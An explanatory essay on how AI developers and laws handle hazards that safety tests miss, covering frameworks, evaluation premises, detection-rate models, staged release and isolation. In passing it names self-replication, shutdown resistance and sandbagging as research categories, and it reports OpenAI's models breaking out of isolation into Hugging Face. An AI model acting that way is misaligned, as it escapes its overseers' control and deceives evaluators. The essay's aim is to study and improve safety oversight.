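Under the second condition, OpenAI does not track a hazard that nobody can test for, so the hazard has no threshold that would require safeguards before release. Manipulation was on the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, but it still has no danger tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with the law. Every other category in the document has three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

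There is a reasonable case for the condition, since a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything. OpenAI also keeps a second list, of "research categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model may be sandbagging, one response OpenAI proposes is to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. It could treat other hazards it cannot yet measure the same way. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but it would avoid treating the lack of a test as a sign of safety. By contrast, Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature.

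### What the law requires

Two jurisdictions have written safety frameworks into law, and they treat unlisted hazards differently. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using information that includes serious incidents and near misses.

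California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
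- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Under California's law, a hazard outside these types is not a catastrophic risk, however many people it could kill. Neither is a hazard that nobody could have foreseen. The law does cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

A duty to search is hard to enforce because a regulator can check that a company followed a procedure but cannot easily show that the company should have found something. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules, and the framework lists exactly the four categories that the European code names. The public document is not detailed enough to show whether OpenAI searched carefully and found nothing else that qualified, or did only a shallow search.

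Penalties could discourage ambitious promises. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises an open-ended search and does it badly might be fined, but it would not be if it had never promised the search.

### From a passed test to a claim of safety

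A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that safety cases for AI often rest on two assumptions. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that before a dangerous capability arrives, testers will see precursors, the weaker or simpler abilities that lead up to it. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

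1. The list contains every capability, and every combination of capabilities, that could lead to severe harm.
2. The testers tested everything on the list.
3. If the model had one of the listed capabilities, the test would have revealed it.
4. The tests revealed none.
5. If later changes are going to make the model, or its successor, dangerous, testers will see precursors in time to act.

These premises imply that the model is safe from severe misuse and misbehaviour for now, and that people will have a warning before this changes. Testers directly observe only the fourth premise.

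People who think every list will miss some hazards reject the first premise. They also have reason to doubt the fifth, because a new tool or purpose can make an ability dangerous without any change in the model for testers to notice. People who think a full list would be too long to test reject the second premise. Those who believe in systematic listing think the first premise could be true, but they should not accept it today, because companies have mostly chosen their two to four risk areas by judgement and seldom explain what they left out.

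Barnett and Thiergart dispute the third premise, which goes unchallenged in all three positions. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result had greatly understated the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove that a model has a capability but cannot establish an upper limit on what it can do.

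They allow a partial exception for misuse. To rule out misuse, testers only have to find everything attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it can do. A developer has advantages over most attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on a dangerous task. These advantages largely disappear if someone steals the model or the developer lets people download it, and they may not be enough against a government. They also do not help with a misaligned model acting by itself, which might use abilities that testers failed to bring out. Further training is also limited, because developers cannot train a model on examples of a kind of software flaw that nobody has discovered.

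Barnett and Thiergart object to the first premise because AI models learn from different material than people do. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that specialists had missed and so had no reason to write a test for.

The fifth premise fails if precursors arrive together with the danger or only shortly before it. If a precursor appears three months before the dangerous capability and a developer tests every six months, there is only a 50% chance that a test falls between the two. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to guarantee a margin by requiring tests to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines more computing with better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, and it dropped the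 requirement in October 2024.

### How much a passed test should reassure people

These objections do not make a passed test worthless. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple model of how much it can miss. They place all dangers on a single scale and let $r(y)$ be the rate at which tests detect danger at level $y$. If a model's true level is $y_t$, the tests may miss some of the danger but cannot find any above $y_t$. The highest level that they detect is therefore a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. The probability that they detect nothing above level $y$ is

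$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Every small stretch of the scale between $y$ and $y_t$ gives the tests another chance to detect the danger, and the formula combines the probabilities that they miss it at each stretch. The table shows how likely the tests are to miss that a model at level 10 has crossed a threshold, for a good set of tests with a detection rate of 2 and a weaker set with a rate of 0.5.

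| Situation | Good tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, same detection rate throughout | 0.005% | 8% |
| Threshold at 5, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Threshold at 8, rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | 82% |

Even weaker tests usually detect that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold if they cover the whole scale, but good tests are of little use if the threshold lies in a range that testers have neglected. If nobody has thought of a hazard, its detection rate is zero. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers only for illustration. Their model also makes testing look easier than it is because it uses a single scale, so a test for hacking can show that a system has reached a certain level of danger even if the danger comes from its skill in biology.

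OpenAI's governance framework also treats a one-time test of a capability as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes it less dependent on the third premise. This precaution helps only with hazards that already have a threshold.

A small calculation shows how the first three premises combine. Let $p$ be the chance, before testing, that a model has a severe hazard, and let $C$ be the coverage of the tests, the share of such hazards that they would detect. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing them is

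$$\frac{p(1-C)}{1-pC}$$

Coverage is the share of hazards that are on the list, times the share of listed hazards that are tested, times the share of tested hazards that the tests reveal. Suppose these shares are 80%, 50% and 70%, and $p$ is 20%.

| Improvement | Coverage | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 15% |
| The list becomes complete | 35% | 14% |
| Testers test everything on the list | 56% | 10% |
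| Tests reveal every hazard they look for | 40% | 13% |

With these made-up numbers, passing the tests lowers the risk only from 20% to 15%. Completing the list helps least, because testers would still test only half of it. But perfect tests of everything on the list would still leave a 5% risk, which only adding the missing hazards could reduce. Adding them would also matter more if they were worse than the listed ones.

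Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to an estimate of risk, so even an accurate test of capability provides only part of that estimate.

### What better coverage would cost

The easiest improvement is for companies to list more hazards and explain what they left out. Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions, and writing down a reason takes very little work. But each added hazard needs a threat model and tests, so a longer list with the same budget means either fewer tests per hazard or more hazards with no tests.

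Reserving money for open-ended search also leaves less for testing known dangers. A small reserve is probably still worthwhile, because a developer that has already run hundreds of tests on listed hazards will have started with the most worrying ones and learns less from each further test. Reserving a tenth of the testing budget, for example, would mostly replace tests of unlikely dangers. The search could still miss a lot, since automated auditors often missed planted behaviours. It would make a difference only if the company also committed to turning strange findings into new threat models.

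Precursor tests can give a warning while a model is still harmless, and the simpler tasks they use are often cheaper to set up. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests just above the current level of danger and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump does not go unnoticed for long. Precursor tests are least reliable for combined tasks, because language models sometimes learn a combined task before they learn all its parts.

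#### Releasing models in stages and reporting incidents

A staged release limits the damage from a hazard that testing missed. If a failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, a trial with 1,000 users who each have 100 sessions will produce about ten cases, probably enough for someone to notice. A full release with 100 million sessions would produce about 10,000 cases. But developers learn little about malicious users from a trial with carefully chosen ones, and they cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

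The main drawback of staged release is delay. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A company may therefore fear that a slow release will lose the market to a less careful rival. Staged release also starts too late for some hazards, because a model can do damage during training or internal use, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

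Incident reports help people find hazards that no company listed, but only after something has gone wrong. They can spread lessons quickly. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but companies can report only the incidents they notice. Reports of near misses would provide more warnings with less harm, although companies may be reluctant to publish embarrassing events that hurt nobody.

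#### The risk of publishing a list

A good published list of dangerous combinations would also save attackers most of the searching, and would stay useful to them until developers fixed the problems or built defenses.

Secrecy also makes dangers easier to miss, because outsiders cannot point out gaps in a list they have never seen, and a developer cannot test for a danger that a competitor has kept secret. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta, which publishes threat scenarios, their highest marks for modelling risks. One scenario describes an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. This description is specific enough for critics to judge whether Meta has missed something, but it gives an attacker almost no information about how to carry out the break-in.

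A sensible compromise is to publish the harms, the individual capabilities and the broad routes, but restrict the exact combinations and the test questions. Jin and colleagues did something like this with *FUSE*, their test of chemical and biological knowledge. They published the method and scores but controlled access to the prompts and answers that could help an attacker. They also stated what the test leaves out, such as agents that work for long periods and groups of models working together, so readers can see its limits without learning anything dangerous.

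Anthropic's policy allows it to remove information from its Risk Reports that people could use to cause harm, but it must disclose that it has done so and show the full report to at least 200 employees. Employees of one company are likely to share some blind spots, so outside reviewers with access to the removed parts would be a better check. The policy requires such a review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

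#### Defences that do not depend on the hazard

Some defences work even if nobody has predicted the danger. Strict isolation can stop a model from reaching outside systems, whatever its reason for trying, and good security makes a model harder to steal for any purpose. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for anything suspicious, including behaviour by its own staff.

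Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are difficult to make for an AI model because nobody designs its inner workings by hand. They are more realistic for its surroundings. For example, an engineer can physically disconnect a test computer from the internet without knowing what the model might do with a connection.

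These defences make models less useful. An agent without internet access cannot do most of the work people want from it, and monitoring everything is expensive and intrusive. Few defences cover every threat. A filter that blocks dangerous answers needs a description of what is dangerous, and people design software barriers against the attacks they can imagine. The isolation around OpenAI's models failed in this way before the Hugging Face intrusion.
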